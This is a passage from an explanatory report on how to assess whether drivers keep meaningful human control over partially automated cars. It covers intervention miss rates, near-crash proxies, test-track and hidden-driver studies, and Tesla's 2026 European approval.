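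This model can still understate the problem, because it usually fits the drivers' slopes to a bell curve and pulls estimates for unusual drivers towards the average. The assessor should therefore plot every driver's line and report the worst few separately. Straight lines also fit poorly if most of the change comes in the first week or two, so the model may need a separate term for that period.

In the Tesla study, Autopilot lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. But one driver, locked out on 12 trips, accounted for most of these, so the decline is weak evidence of how the other thirteen drivers changed.

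### When the software changes halfway through

In July 2018, partway through the Volvo research, a dealership installed an update that changed how the car warned drivers to hold the wheel. Before the update, an orange steering-wheel icon appeared with a text message, followed by a warning sound, then a sustained sound as Pilot Assist switched off. After it, the icon showed two hands on a wheel and turned red if the driver did not steer. The sounds repeated, then became pulses before Pilot Assist switched off. The car still used a sensor that detected turning force on the wheel.

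Group A drove before this update and group C after it. In the second half of the month, drivers using Pilot Assist took both hands off the wheel for an average of 11.1 seconds at a time in group A and 3.8 seconds in group C. The new warnings may explain the difference, and Volvo's representatives considered the shorter periods consistent with what the company intended.

But group C differed in other ways. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways and trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. Group C's cars also had an earlier update, from June 2017, that kept the automated steering active in more places. Reagan told IIHS that the researchers could not be sure whether the software explained the differences between groups.

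The dealership's paperwork for the 2017 update gave little detail, so a researcher drove a familiar route of about 60 miles to find out what had changed. Volvo later told the researchers that the updates also let drivers steer more before the lane centring became inactive. An assessor of meaningful human control would want to know that when the update is installed, because it affects how driver and car share authority over the steering.

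The assessor should log the software version for every trip and repeat a fixed test drive after each update. She should also log the settings, since owners could reverse part of Tesla's 2023 recall remedy through them. If cars receive an update on different dates, she can compare those that have it with those that don't yet. When an update changes the driver monitoring, she should repeat the first-week measurements, because drivers have to learn new warnings.

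### Dropouts, winter and being watched

Suppose five wary drivers look away 6% of the time and five relaxed ones 20%, for an average of 13%. If the wary drivers stop using the automation, the average among remaining users rises to 20%, although none of them looks away more than before. Reagan and colleagues think something similar probably exaggerated the differences in their first trial, because some drivers used Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up. The assessor should report the trend for people who used the automation throughout, along with how many people stopped and how they drove before stopping.

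Seasons can also produce a false trend. If everyone starts in June, the six-month measurement falls in December, when the commuter drives home in the dark and may watch the road more closely for that reason alone. Starting a few drivers each month spreads the seasons across all stages of the study. The waiting group also helps if its members drive in the same area over the same months.

Repeated questions can teach people what to notice. A commuter who has to say every few months how much room her car left beside vans may start watching for them. To check for this, the assessor can question a randomly chosen part of the group only at the start and end, and compare their recordings with everyone else's. If the drivers who answered more questions also watch the road more closely, the study has probably made them better supervisors than ordinary owners, and its results will overstate how well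 ordinary owners supervise their cars.

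## Judging the ability to intervene when failures are rare

A driver's ability to intervene matters most when the automation errs, but errors are so rare that even a year of recordings gives an assessor few occasions to judge it. Suppose an assessor records 80 drivers for a year, and each drives 15,000 km with the automation on, for a total of 1.2 million km. The recordings contain 240 occasions when a driver needed to intervene, an average of one every 5,000 km and three per driver. On 12 of those occasions (5%), the driver intervened too late or not at all.

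### Which interventions were needed?

She can't get those 240 moments by counting takeovers, because the count would include routine turns and stops and leave out every time the driver should have taken over but didn't.

Whether an intervention was needed depends on what would have happened without it. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) applies a similar test to automatic emergency braking. The system's prediction of a collision counts as correct if the collision would have happened had the car not slowed down. Nobody can observe that, so the method assumes the car would have kept to its path with constant acceleration.

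This works for a car closing on a stationary lorry, but it is harder to apply when other people might have reacted. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo handled this. Trained operators sat in its test cars, and when an operator switched the automation off, Waymo simulated what its software would have done next. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, a second model estimated whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. Over 6.1 million miles, 29 simulations ended in contact, fewer than 0.1% of the total.

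Waymo wanted to predict contacts, but the assessor needs a broader test. If a cyclist would have had to swerve to avoid the car, the driver should have acted first. The assessor should assume that other road users carry on normally and do nothing to avoid the car. Under this rule, a driver can miss a needed intervention even if no harm follows. The commuter misses one if she doesn't notice the car drifting towards a cyclist, who then brakes, or if she lets the car run a red light at an empty junction. The forty-centimetre gap beside the vans called for intervention only if someone was unloading and the assessor's written rules include a minimum clearance.

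Some collisions are weak evidence of an operator's ability to correct the automation because no driver could have prevented them. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts that Schwall and colleagues also report, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) identifies unpreventable collisions by repeatedly simulating a skilled, attentive driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver crashes in more than, say, half the runs, the method treats the collision as not reasonably avoidable.

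If the commuter's car swerves toward a cyclist and leaves her half a second to respond, she isn't to blame, but she also couldn't have intervened in time. The assessor should count the event, because removing it would make the commuter's control look better than it was. The record should note that the automation caused the event, not the driver's inattention.

### Finding events that nobody reported

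The American SHRP 2 study recorded about 3,400 drivers between 2010 and 2013. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, explain how the researchers found crashes and near-crashes in 5.5 million trip files. They identified some events from drivers' reports, automatic crash alerts or a button drivers could press. Reviewers noticed others while watching video for another purpose. The most systematic method was to search the data for signs such as braking at 0.65 g or more (0.3 g on a freeway) or a sharp swerve one way and back. Reviewers then used the video to discard false alarms. They confirmed 1,549 crashes, including clipped kerbs, and 2,705 near-crashes, or about one event per 1,300 files.

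Searching for hard braking has an obvious weakness here, because a driver who never notices the danger doesn't brake. The assessor needs several kinds of search:

| Where to look | What it finds | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking and swerving | Late, forceful corrections | Early, gentle corrections, and drivers who did nothing |
| Short time to collision, or a car about to cross a lane line | Conflicts, whether or not the driver reacted | Hazards that the sensors did not detect |
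| Speed and position matched to a map of limits and signals | Rule violations | Temporary signs and roadworks |
| Drivers' own reports | Events that worried them | Events they never noticed |
| Randomly chosen video | Events of any kind that the cameras show | Events outside the sample |

Wang and Zhou's thresholds are a reasonable starting point for the second row. They flagged a takeover for review if, for example, the time to collision fell below two seconds or the car was less than a second from crossing a lane line. The assessor can apply the same thresholds to driving without takeovers.

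They also fitted a model of how people brake after taking over, then compared its behaviour with the automation's over one second from the same starting point. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than it would have under the model. Including this comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, but it could help the assessor choose clips in which the automation braked unusually late and the driver did nothing.

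Reviewers will disagree about some clips. When Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals for 79.4% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.53). These labels mostly described visible manoeuvres, such as a turn or a lane change. Judging what would have happened without the driver is harder, so the assessor should report the miss rate both with and without the disputed events.

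### Estimating how many she overlooked

Random video lets her check the other searches. At an average of 60 km/h, 1.2 million km takes 20,000 hours. Suppose reviewers watch a random 1,000 hours without knowing what the searches flagged. They find 15 needed interventions, of which 12 are already among the 240. The searches therefore caught 80% of the events in the sample, which gives

estimated total = 240 ÷ 0.80 = 300.

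She has probably overlooked about 60 events, and drivers may have missed a larger share of these than of the events that produced a takeover or hard braking. If the driver missed one of the three new events in the sample, she would estimate 20 misses among the 60. The overall miss rate would then be (12 + 20) ÷ 300, or about 11%, more than double the original 5%.

An estimate based on three events is very rough. The usual 95% range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to 12 to 175 overlooked events. Even so, the estimate is enough to show her that the searches may be missing a serious problem. She can improve it by having reviewers watch more of the driving where she expects trouble. If they watch one in five hours of driving past parked vehicles and one in fifty elsewhere, each new event counts as five in the first group and fifty in the second.

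### How much 240 events can show

Even if the list of 240 is complete, another year with similar drivers would probably not produce exactly 12 misses. One common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of events, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 240, the interval runs from about 2.9% to 8.5%. The limit for the commuter's street was 5%, so these data can't show whether drivers meet it.

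The formula treats the events as independent, but someone who looks at her phone during one needed intervention is likely to do so during another. The assessor can adjust for this with

effective number of events = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of events per driver and *ρ* is the correlation between events from the same driver. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 240 events are worth 240 ÷ 1.6 = 150 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 2.5% to 9.7%.

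Accounting for repeated events from the same driver also widens the interval in real data. Wang and Zhou found that 78.5% of conflicts became more dangerous after the automation switched off, with an interval of 75.6% to 80.9% that accounts for these repeats. Treating the events as independent would have given about 76.7% to 80.3%.

A perfect record also leaves some uncertainty. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent events is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance has to be no more than 5% when *p* is 0.01. That takes 299 events, or about 1.5 million km at one event per 5,000 km. If each driver has three events, and outcomes for the same driver have a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 480 events and 2.4 million km. The assessor has to assume the correlation, because it can't be estimated from data without misses.

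Better automation makes this harder, because if an update halves the number of errors, a test must cover twice the distance to observe as many of them. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) calls it practically infeasible to show through test drives alone that an automated system is safe, because that would take millions of kilometres.

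An assessor can separate how often a dangerous situation arises, how well people can control it and how severe the harm would be, then use the first two to estimate how often drivers will miss a needed intervention. Ordinary driving shows how often the car needs correcting, and an experiment can provide more evidence about how often drivers succeed. For example, if a car needs one intervention per 5,000 km and drivers miss 5% of them, they will miss one per 100,000 km on average. This estimate is only valid if the experimental failures resemble real ones and the drivers behave as they would on an everyday trip.

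### Can near-misses stand in for crashes?

Near-misses are an attractive source of evidence because they are more common than accidents. Seacrist (2020) notes that using near-crashes as proxies for crashes makes risk estimates more precise, although the two differ in some of their contributing factors.

Ronald Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, argues that collections of safety-critical events such as near-crashes are not valid evidence about the causes of serious crashes. Researchers largely define a near-crash by the driver's evasive manoeuvre, whereas people define a crash by its consequences. In the 100-Car study, an American naturalistic study from the early 2000s, drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. The contrast was sharper for lorry drivers, who made no avoidance manoeuvre in 1.5% of one study's safety-critical events but in 43.8% of crashes that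 killed or injured someone.

This objection is especially serious when assessing control. Many near-crashes would have been crashes if somebody had not intervened, so a miss rate calculated from them will be too low. Near-crashes can also misrepresent the effect of fatigue. Knipling cites a study of lorry drivers in which safety-critical events were more common when the drivers were less tired, perhaps because an alert driver is more likely to make the manoeuvre that gets an event recorded.

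In the 100-Car study, the factors that precipitated crashes were distributed differently from those that precipitated near-crashes, with a correlation of only 0.18. Defenders can point to the weather, which was distributed almost identically across the two (0.99), but the precipitating factors are more relevant to intervention. Drivers with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes, though this relationship was modest (0.21).

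Jonasson, in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, found a severe discrepancy between crashes and near-crashes in which the driver's car hit, or nearly hit, the one ahead. She thought those crashes had little relevance to improving traffic safety, so she did not conclude that researchers should rely on them instead. Most crashes in the 100-Car study were very minor, so they are also a poor standard for judging near-crashes.

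*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2 and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It supports using near-crashes to model high- and moderate-severity events, but leaves their validity for extreme crashes to future research. Sorting by severity improves on treating all near-crashes alike, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because a severe near-crash can still be one in which the driver reacted.

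Knipling accepts narrower uses, such as comparing hard braking with forward collisions in traffic. Near-misses in the commuter's car are good evidence of where the automation needs correcting, but the assessor shouldn't use them to estimate how often drivers fail to correct it.

### Staging a failure on a test track

On a closed track, the assessor can choose the failure and make a collision harmless. The commuter might drive her usual model of car for forty minutes while the automation works normally, before it steers without warning towards a foam van door. An engineer with a second brake pedal can stop the car if necessary, and the recording shows when the commuter looked up and what she did.

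A track test avoids the frequent failures of the Delft simulator study and uses a real car. After the first failure, though, the commuter will expect another, so the main result should come from one failure per driver. This also avoids the problem of repeated events from the same person. If 59 drivers all respond in time, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that failure, under those conditions, is below 5%. If only 17 drivers were tested, as in Pipkorn and colleagues' test-track study, and all responded in time, the assessor could only say that the rate is below about 16%.

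The evaluator should copy the test failures from events in the road recordings, including their timing. An engineer who invents failures may choose a dramatic swerve that anyone would notice, whereas the real car tends to drift. The test is best run after months of ordinary use, when drivers have developed habits. Even then, people know they are on a test track and may put their phones away, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

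### A hidden driver in a traffic jam

Researchers can make the test more like ordinary driving by having a hidden human driver play the part of the automation. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) did this with eight professional driving assessors from CBR, the Dutch licensing authority, who train new driving examiners. The researchers, from Eindhoven, Delft and CBR, wanted to know what a licensing test should require of someone who uses Level 3 automation.

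Each participant sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel and pedals. A wall hid the front seats, and a screen on it showed live video of the road ahead. A professional driver in the front imitated an automated traffic-jam system that kept the car in its lane at up to 60 km/h. While the system was on, participants could take their hands off the wheel, their feet off the pedals and their eyes off the road, but they had to take over by pressing two buttons when it signalled. The professional driver controlled the car throughout.

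An experimenter beside the participant triggered the requests to take over, in response to things such as roadworks, a tunnel or a motorcycle, and sometimes at random. There were 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and participants also took over 43 times without being asked. They thought aloud throughout, and the researchers used a language model to find recurring themes in the transcripts.

Participants described checking their mirrors and blind spots as soon as a request to take over came. They wanted to know the reason for it, and when they couldn't see one, some wondered whether they had missed a hazard. They took over unprompted when the car left a large gap or held up traffic. Most kept supervising even though the rules allowed them to stop, and they needed a clear sign of whether they or the system had control. One participant who pressed the buttons too early thought the system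 hadn't responded.

These themes give an assessor better criteria than reaction time alone. Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose testing whether drivers scan the surroundings, look for the cause of a request to take over, step in before the system asks and confirm who is in control. They also cite an earlier road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to become as attentive to the road as in normal manual driving. A driver can therefore have her hands back on the wheel well before she is watching the road as usual.

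The study gives no miss rate, because the researchers analysed what participants said, not whether they responded in time. Even if participants had responded in time to all 34 urgent requests, this would only have shown a miss rate below about 8%, or below about 16% with the within-driver correlation of 0.3 from the example. The commuter's task is also different, because her car can fail without issuing a request. The 43 unprompted takeovers are closer to her situation, but many occurred because two of the four experimenters tended to let awkward situations develop, such as a large gap.

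Other features of the study may have made participants more attentive. They were thinking aloud, the experimental part lasted only 73 minutes on average, and the consent procedure had told them that this was a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, meaning that a hidden person operates it. The search for congestion also took some of them onto roads with traffic lights, where such a system would not normally work. Other language models given the same prompt produced between four and eight overlapping themes, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. But nobody compared the themes with an independent human analysis, which might have found something the models missed.

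### What an assessor may stage on a public road

Bazilinskyy and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and participants' written consent, and explained the details of the hidden-driver arrangement afterwards. The professional driver could abandon the script if it became risky. Participants could not cause a crash by missing a request, so the experiment exposed other road users to little extra danger. It may have annoyed some of them, since the car sometimes drove slowly and left large gaps.

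Staging a silent failure is harder to justify. Testing whether the commuter notices her car drifting towards a cyclist would mean making a car drift towards a cyclist who has not agreed to take part. A safety driver reduces the risk but can also react too late. A sensible rule is to stage an error on a public road only if nobody would be in danger even if both the participant and the safety driver failed to respond. For example, the car could miss an exit or drift slightly within its lane on an empty road. Errors involving a pedestrian, cyclist or oncoming car should be staged on a test track with dummies.

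This rule limits what the assessor can learn, because drivers may respond differently to a missed exit than to a cyclist in danger. But the missed exit can still show how long they take to notice that the car is doing the wrong thing.

Asking for consent can also distort the test, because a driver who knows that a failure is coming will watch for it. The assessor can ask for consent to a few harmless staged errors at unspecified times over six months, then explain each one soon afterwards and let the driver withdraw the recording. The assessor should not conceal real faults. If the recordings show that the car repeatedly fails to detect cyclists, the assessor has to warn the drivers and the maker, even if the warning spoils the study.

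### What experts reveal about ordinary drivers

The CBR professionals recognised that they were not typical drivers. One attributed his alertness to his job, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less often. Bazilinskyy and colleagues treat the participants' behaviour as a standard for driving-test candidates, not as a prediction of what most people do.

If attentive professionals can't correct an error in time, the commuter probably can't either, and the designers need to change the car. Success by the professionals is less informative, because it shows only that someone who is skilled, rested and paying attention can correct the error. The same limitation applies to evidence from Waymo's operators, since the company trained them to concentrate on monitoring the car.

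The gap between experts and ordinary drivers helps show why drivers miss failures. Suppose both groups face the same staged failures, and experts miss 2% while ordinary drivers miss 20%. There is enough time for a person to respond, so the assessor should look for the cause of the gap in training, attention or the information the car gives its driver. If both groups miss 20%, more training is unlikely to help much.

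A driving test can't by itself show whether someone will be ready to intervene when failures are rare. The Dutch test lasts about 30 minutes, which Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge is too short to show whether a driver can keep supervising through a long, monotonous drive. A candidate who checks every mirror beside an examiner may still be thinking about a meeting six months later when her car needs her to intervene.

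## Reaching a verdict and keeping it current

After a year, the assessor has drivers' ratings, gaze recordings, test-track results and a list of needed interventions, and must judge whether the car is under meaningful human control. Combining this evidence into a single score could hide a dangerous failure. A car that gives every van crew a metre of room might have a high average, but it is still dangerous if its driver can't correct it when it drifts towards a lorry.

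She should instead judge each of the six requirements separately, for each type of road and each group of users. Where she has a measured rate, the car meets the requirement if the whole 95% interval falls on the acceptable side of the limit she wrote down beforehand. It fails if the whole interval falls on the other side, and the result is unresolved if the interval includes the limit. If the car fails any requirement on a type of road, it is not under meaningful human control there, however well it does on the other five.

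### Eighty drivers and twelve misses

The 80 drivers in the invented fleet missed 12 of 240 needed interventions, or 5%, and rated their sense of control at 8.6 out of 10 on average. The car kept the agreed clearance nearly every time it passed people unloading, and it always yielded when drivers steered or braked. But on motorways they used every week, drivers looked away from the road 28% of the time with the automation on, compared with 17% when driving by hand.

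The assessor had decided beforehand to separate familiar motorways from other roads, and a driver's first three months from later use.

| Road and stage of use | Needed interventions | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval | Against the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 140 | 3 | 2.1% | 0.7% to 6.1% | Unresolved |
| Unfamiliar motorways | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 12.9% | Unresolved |
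| Familiar motorways, first three months | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.9% to 23.6% | Unresolved |
| Familiar motorways, after three months | 40 | 7 | 17.5% | 8.7% to 32.0% | Not met |

She concludes that drivers who have used this car for more than three months do not have meaningful human control over it on familiar motorways. She might call her confidence moderate, because the gaze recordings and the missed interventions both support this verdict, but there were only 40 events and some came from the same drivers. If those 40 counted as only 30 independent events, the lower bound of the interval would still be about 7.9%, so her verdict would not change.

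On city streets, drivers probably meet the limit, but she can't yet say so with 95% confidence. If the miss rate stayed the same, she would need roughly 230 events instead of 140. Until then, the result is unresolved and should not be advertised as a pass.

### Choosing a remedy

The pattern of failures suggests what to fix.

| What the evidence shows | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Skilled, attentive drivers also respond too late | Redesign the car so that it errs less abruptly or warns earlier |
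| Drivers respond in time when they are watching, but often they aren't | Stricter driver monitoring |
| Drivers watch the road but expect the wrong thing from the car | Training and a clearer display |
| Failures are concentrated on certain roads or in certain weather | A narrower operational design domain |
| No ordinary driver can do what the maker asks | Move responsibility to the maker |

Suppose drivers were looking away in six of the seven misses on familiar motorways, and the same drivers caught nearly all the staged failures on a test track. The obvious remedy is monitoring that adds up glances away from the road over thirty seconds. Training is less promising, because Tesla drivers in the interviews already knew they had to stay alert. If the miss rate stays high even with this monitoring, the maker should stop offering the automation on those motorways or limit how long it can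 stay on.

Making a named person at the manufacturer responsible can help with tracing, but it doesn't give the driver more time. The manufacturer also has to make the car handle those situations by itself, or withdraw the feature where it can't.

### When the measures disagree

Drivers' high ratings of their own control don't offset the poor gaze results here, because the ratings are evidence only of perceived control. For each requirement, the assessor should decide beforehand which measure is most direct and give it priority. For the ability to intervene, the most direct measure is the share of needed interventions that drivers missed. The verdict should still include the ratings, because drivers who feel fully in control have little reason to change what they do.

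Other conflicts are harder to resolve. If drivers look away a lot but miss nothing, they may be choosing safe moments, or the study may have too few events to show the danger. The assessor should leave the result unresolved and stage failures on a track. If drivers watch the road and still miss things, they may not understand what they see, so the assessor should look again at their predictions. If they do well on the track but badly on the road, the road result should decide the verdict on ordinary use.

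### A fixed limit or a comparison with manual driving?

Because the 5% limit is fixed, everyone knows it before the data come in, it can reflect the law, and a maker can't meet it by choosing a weak competitor for comparison. But nobody can derive 5% from first principles, and a limit that sounds strict may demand more of automated cars than human drivers manage without automation.

A comparison with manual driving avoids this by testing whether automation makes things better or worse. But the result depends on which kind of manual driving the assessor uses as the baseline. In Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval of its supervised self-driving system, the system's rate of major collisions on North American arterial roads was 69% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It was 90% lower than that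 of older Teslas without those features.

The two standards can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. Tesla wanted permission for its car to exceed the speed limit it detects when surrounding traffic does. It sampled 708 European cases of this and found that, in 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic, so it was unremarkable compared with other drivers. A Swedish transport authority applied the legal limit instead. It recommended voting against approval unless Tesla changed the system, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026).

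Comparing crash rates has another weakness as a test of human control, because a low rate may only mean that the automation rarely errs. The test could also become easier to pass over time if people who rarely drive by hand become worse drivers.

The most sensible approach is to use both a fixed minimum and a comparison. A fixed minimum suits the ability and authority to intervene and the tracing condition, because a driver either has enough control to correct the car or doesn't. A comparison suits gaze and crash rates. In the invented case, the rise from 17% to 28% shows how much more drivers look away with the automation on, and the 5% limit is used to judge whether they still supervise well enough.

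### Who may set the acceptable level?

A public authority should set the limit and publish its reasons. It should answer to people like the van crew and the cyclist, who bear some of the risk without having bought the system. The assessor shouldn't set the limit alone, because doing so means judging how much risk people should bear. The maker shouldn't set it either, because a lenient limit is more profitable.

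In the European Union, a committee of experts from the member states votes on exemptions such as Tesla's. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that the committee deliberates in private. The committee's defenders can reply that its members represent elected governments and have technical knowledge that most voters lack. Makers also share commercially sensitive information during approval, as the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, points out in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. But an authority could publish the acceptable rate of missed interventions, and the result of testing against it, without revealing how the car works.

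### What the rules require from real use

Authorities already require some evidence from ordinary driving, though most of it concerns failures and crashes.

| Rules | Do they cover the commuter's car? | Do they measure human control? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance | Yes, where countries apply it | Partly, through checks on the driver's hands and eyes |
| UN rules on automated driving, approved in June 2026 | No, they cover systems that do all the driving | Mostly not, since nobody has to supervise the system while it drives |
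| US crash reporting | Yes | No, only crashes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 72 | Not directly | Article 14 requires it by design, without setting a miss rate |

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The amended version has detailed rules on supervision, as Tesla's requested exemptions show. Tesla asked to omit some of the requests to put hands on the wheel when a camera could watch the driver, and to let the car begin manoeuvres such as lane changes even if it had detected an inattentive driver. Makers must report on their systems in use, normally every year. These reports can show whether warnings are becoming more common, but an assessor still needs to know what drivers missed when no warning sounded.

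The June 2026 rules require makers to present a safety case, which is a reasoned argument backed by evidence, and to monitor their vehicles after sale. The monitoring could reveal how often a system errs, but for systems that hand control back to a person, the assessor would still have to study the handover.

In the United States, the version of NHTSA's Standing General Order that took effect in June 2025 covers crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Makers must report such a crash if, for example, it killed someone, an airbag deployed or the car hit a pedestrian. The order doesn't cover near misses, such as when a driver fails to notice a cyclist but doesn't hit them. NHTSA can gather more when it investigates. In its Autopilot inquiry, which led to the later check on Tesla's recall, it asked Tesla and other makers for details of control authority, driver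 engagement and operational design domains, and evaluated cars itself. That is much closer to an assessment of control, but NHTSA did it for a single investigation and not as routine monitoring.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to meaningful human control. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and being able to override or stop it. Article 72 requires providers to collect data throughout the system's life and check that it still complies, including with the human oversight requirements. These duties have yet to take effect, and the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval law. Lawmakers must take requirements such as Article 14 into account when they write future vehicle rules, but the commuter can't rely on either article against her car's maker.

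### What an event data recorder can trace

An event data recorder stores information such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. EU law has required one in every new car since July 2024. These data are a useful start for the tracing condition because they can show whether the driver braked and how long before the impact.

Recorder data alone can't show who should be held responsible for a crash, because investigators also need the maker's records of the software, the warnings and the design decisions behind them. EU law also requires the data to be anonymous and lets authorities use them only for crash research and analysis, so they are ill suited to identifying a responsible person.

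The recording also covers only a short period before a crash. NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 to lengthen that period from five seconds to 20, which would show more of a driver's late reaction but not her habits. Recorders keep no data from uneventful trips, so a maker that wants its cars to meet the tracing condition also has to log a sample of ordinary driving.

### Tesla's European approval

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, on city streets as well as motorways, but it is still Level 2. RDW said that the driver remains responsible and must be able to take over immediately, but does not have to keep their hands on the wheel. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are available. If a driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the car temporarily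 blocks the system.

Because Tesla's system doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission is examining whether the system provides an equivalent level of safety. This requires a comparison rather than a check against a fixed limit, so it matters how well Tesla's evidence shows that drivers supervise the car.

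Tesla's main figure on attention covers 513 million lane changes in North America. In only 2.5% of them had the driver received an inattention warning in the previous seven seconds, which Tesla takes as a sign of "high driver attentiveness". But a driver can be inattentive without triggering a warning, as the driver of the Ford in San Antonio was. Tesla acknowledges that the figure comes from its North American driver monitoring system, and RDW said in April that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so the figure is a weak guide to Dutch drivers.

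Tesla also reports that drivers using the system on highways had 67% fewer "fatigue events" than those driving its cars manually. But people may use the system and drive manually at different times of day, and Tesla concedes that its fleet data don't control for time of day, weather or traffic density. It describes its comparisons as observational, not causal.

The European evidence has a different problem: it comes from Tesla's engineering drivers. They made at least one relevant check before the car crossed the line in over 90% of their lane changes. A look at the car's screen counted as a check, even though a driver can look at a screen without learning what is in the next lane. Tesla also trains these drivers to use the system with as little human input as possible. That makes sense for testing the automation, but it makes their behavior weak evidence of how a commuter behaves in her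 fourth month of using it.

Tesla's figures for emergency braking in Europe show why an assessor should keep road types apart.

| European road type | Emergency braking per million miles, supervised self-driving | Manual driving with active safety |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 7.6 | 112.6 |
| Arterial roads | 6.7 | 303.8 |
| Urban collector roads | 119.3 | 454.4 |
| Local access roads | 682.7 | 653.6 |

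Across all four road types combined, there were about 72 activations per million miles with the system and 292 without it, a reduction of 75%. There was no reduction on local access roads, which might have vans along the kerb. Tesla points out that this result rests on only 37 activations over 54,000 miles, so the true rate could be considerably lower or higher, and an assessor would call the result unresolved. Tesla also says that the rate was 77% to 97% lower on the other roads, but its regression shows a reduction of only about 70% on urban collectors.

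### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs, spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and had its own data experts review Tesla's statistics. It also compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. This check was far more thorough than most assessors could manage, and it gives good reason to believe the system worked as RDW required.

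RDW did not say in either of its two public explanations how often ordinary drivers failed to intervene when they needed to. In April, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. In June, it said only that the system was "at least as safe".

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", a term RDW doesn't define in its explanation. That is about 600 km per car, and no Dutch customer could have used the system for much more than ten weeks, so most would still have been learning. If drivers needed to intervene once every 5,000 km, as in the invented case, they would have needed to intervene 4,800 times over the 24 million km. A 5% miss rate would mean 240 misses, all of which could have ended without an incident.

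Soon after the approval, ETSC asked about this gap in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It requested public evidence on how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and asked how RDW had assessed overreliance after days, weeks and months of use. It later urged ministers not to recognise the approval without independent answers and real-world evidence from Dutch roads. ETSC also reported that the Danish motoring association, in its own assessment, had found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

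After approval, RDW receives Tesla's reports every month instead of every year, and in late November it said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This is close supervision by the standards of vehicle approval, but for an assessment of human control, the public evidence leaves open whether the driver can intervene.

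### Where the approval stands in December 2026

Tesla has since made concessions. It now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after the German transport minister called the old name somewhat misleading. In November, RDW approved a cut in how far drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 130 km/h motorway, this lowers the maximum setting from 195 to 143 km/h. The margin also resets to zero each time the driver starts the car. These changes to the margin partly meet the Swedish position but still allow speeding.

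According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, a further update will warn distracted drivers earlier and require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The system will count distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation. RDW tested the update and said it found no negative effects.

Twelve EU countries, with about 29% of the EU's population, now allow the system. EU-wide approval requires at least 15 countries with 65% of the population. Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026) reports that the committee's draft agenda for 15 December lists a "possible vote", the first agenda for this case to do so. Germany's support would bring the total to about 47%, so Tesla would still need France, or Spain and Poland together.

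The outcome was still open in early December. In *Tesla FSD*, Matta describes a letter of 27 November in which the Commission said the system still needed changes to resolve safety concerns, without making clear which ones. Jakobi says the existing national approvals will lapse after six months if the committee rejects the proposal.

### When a verdict expires

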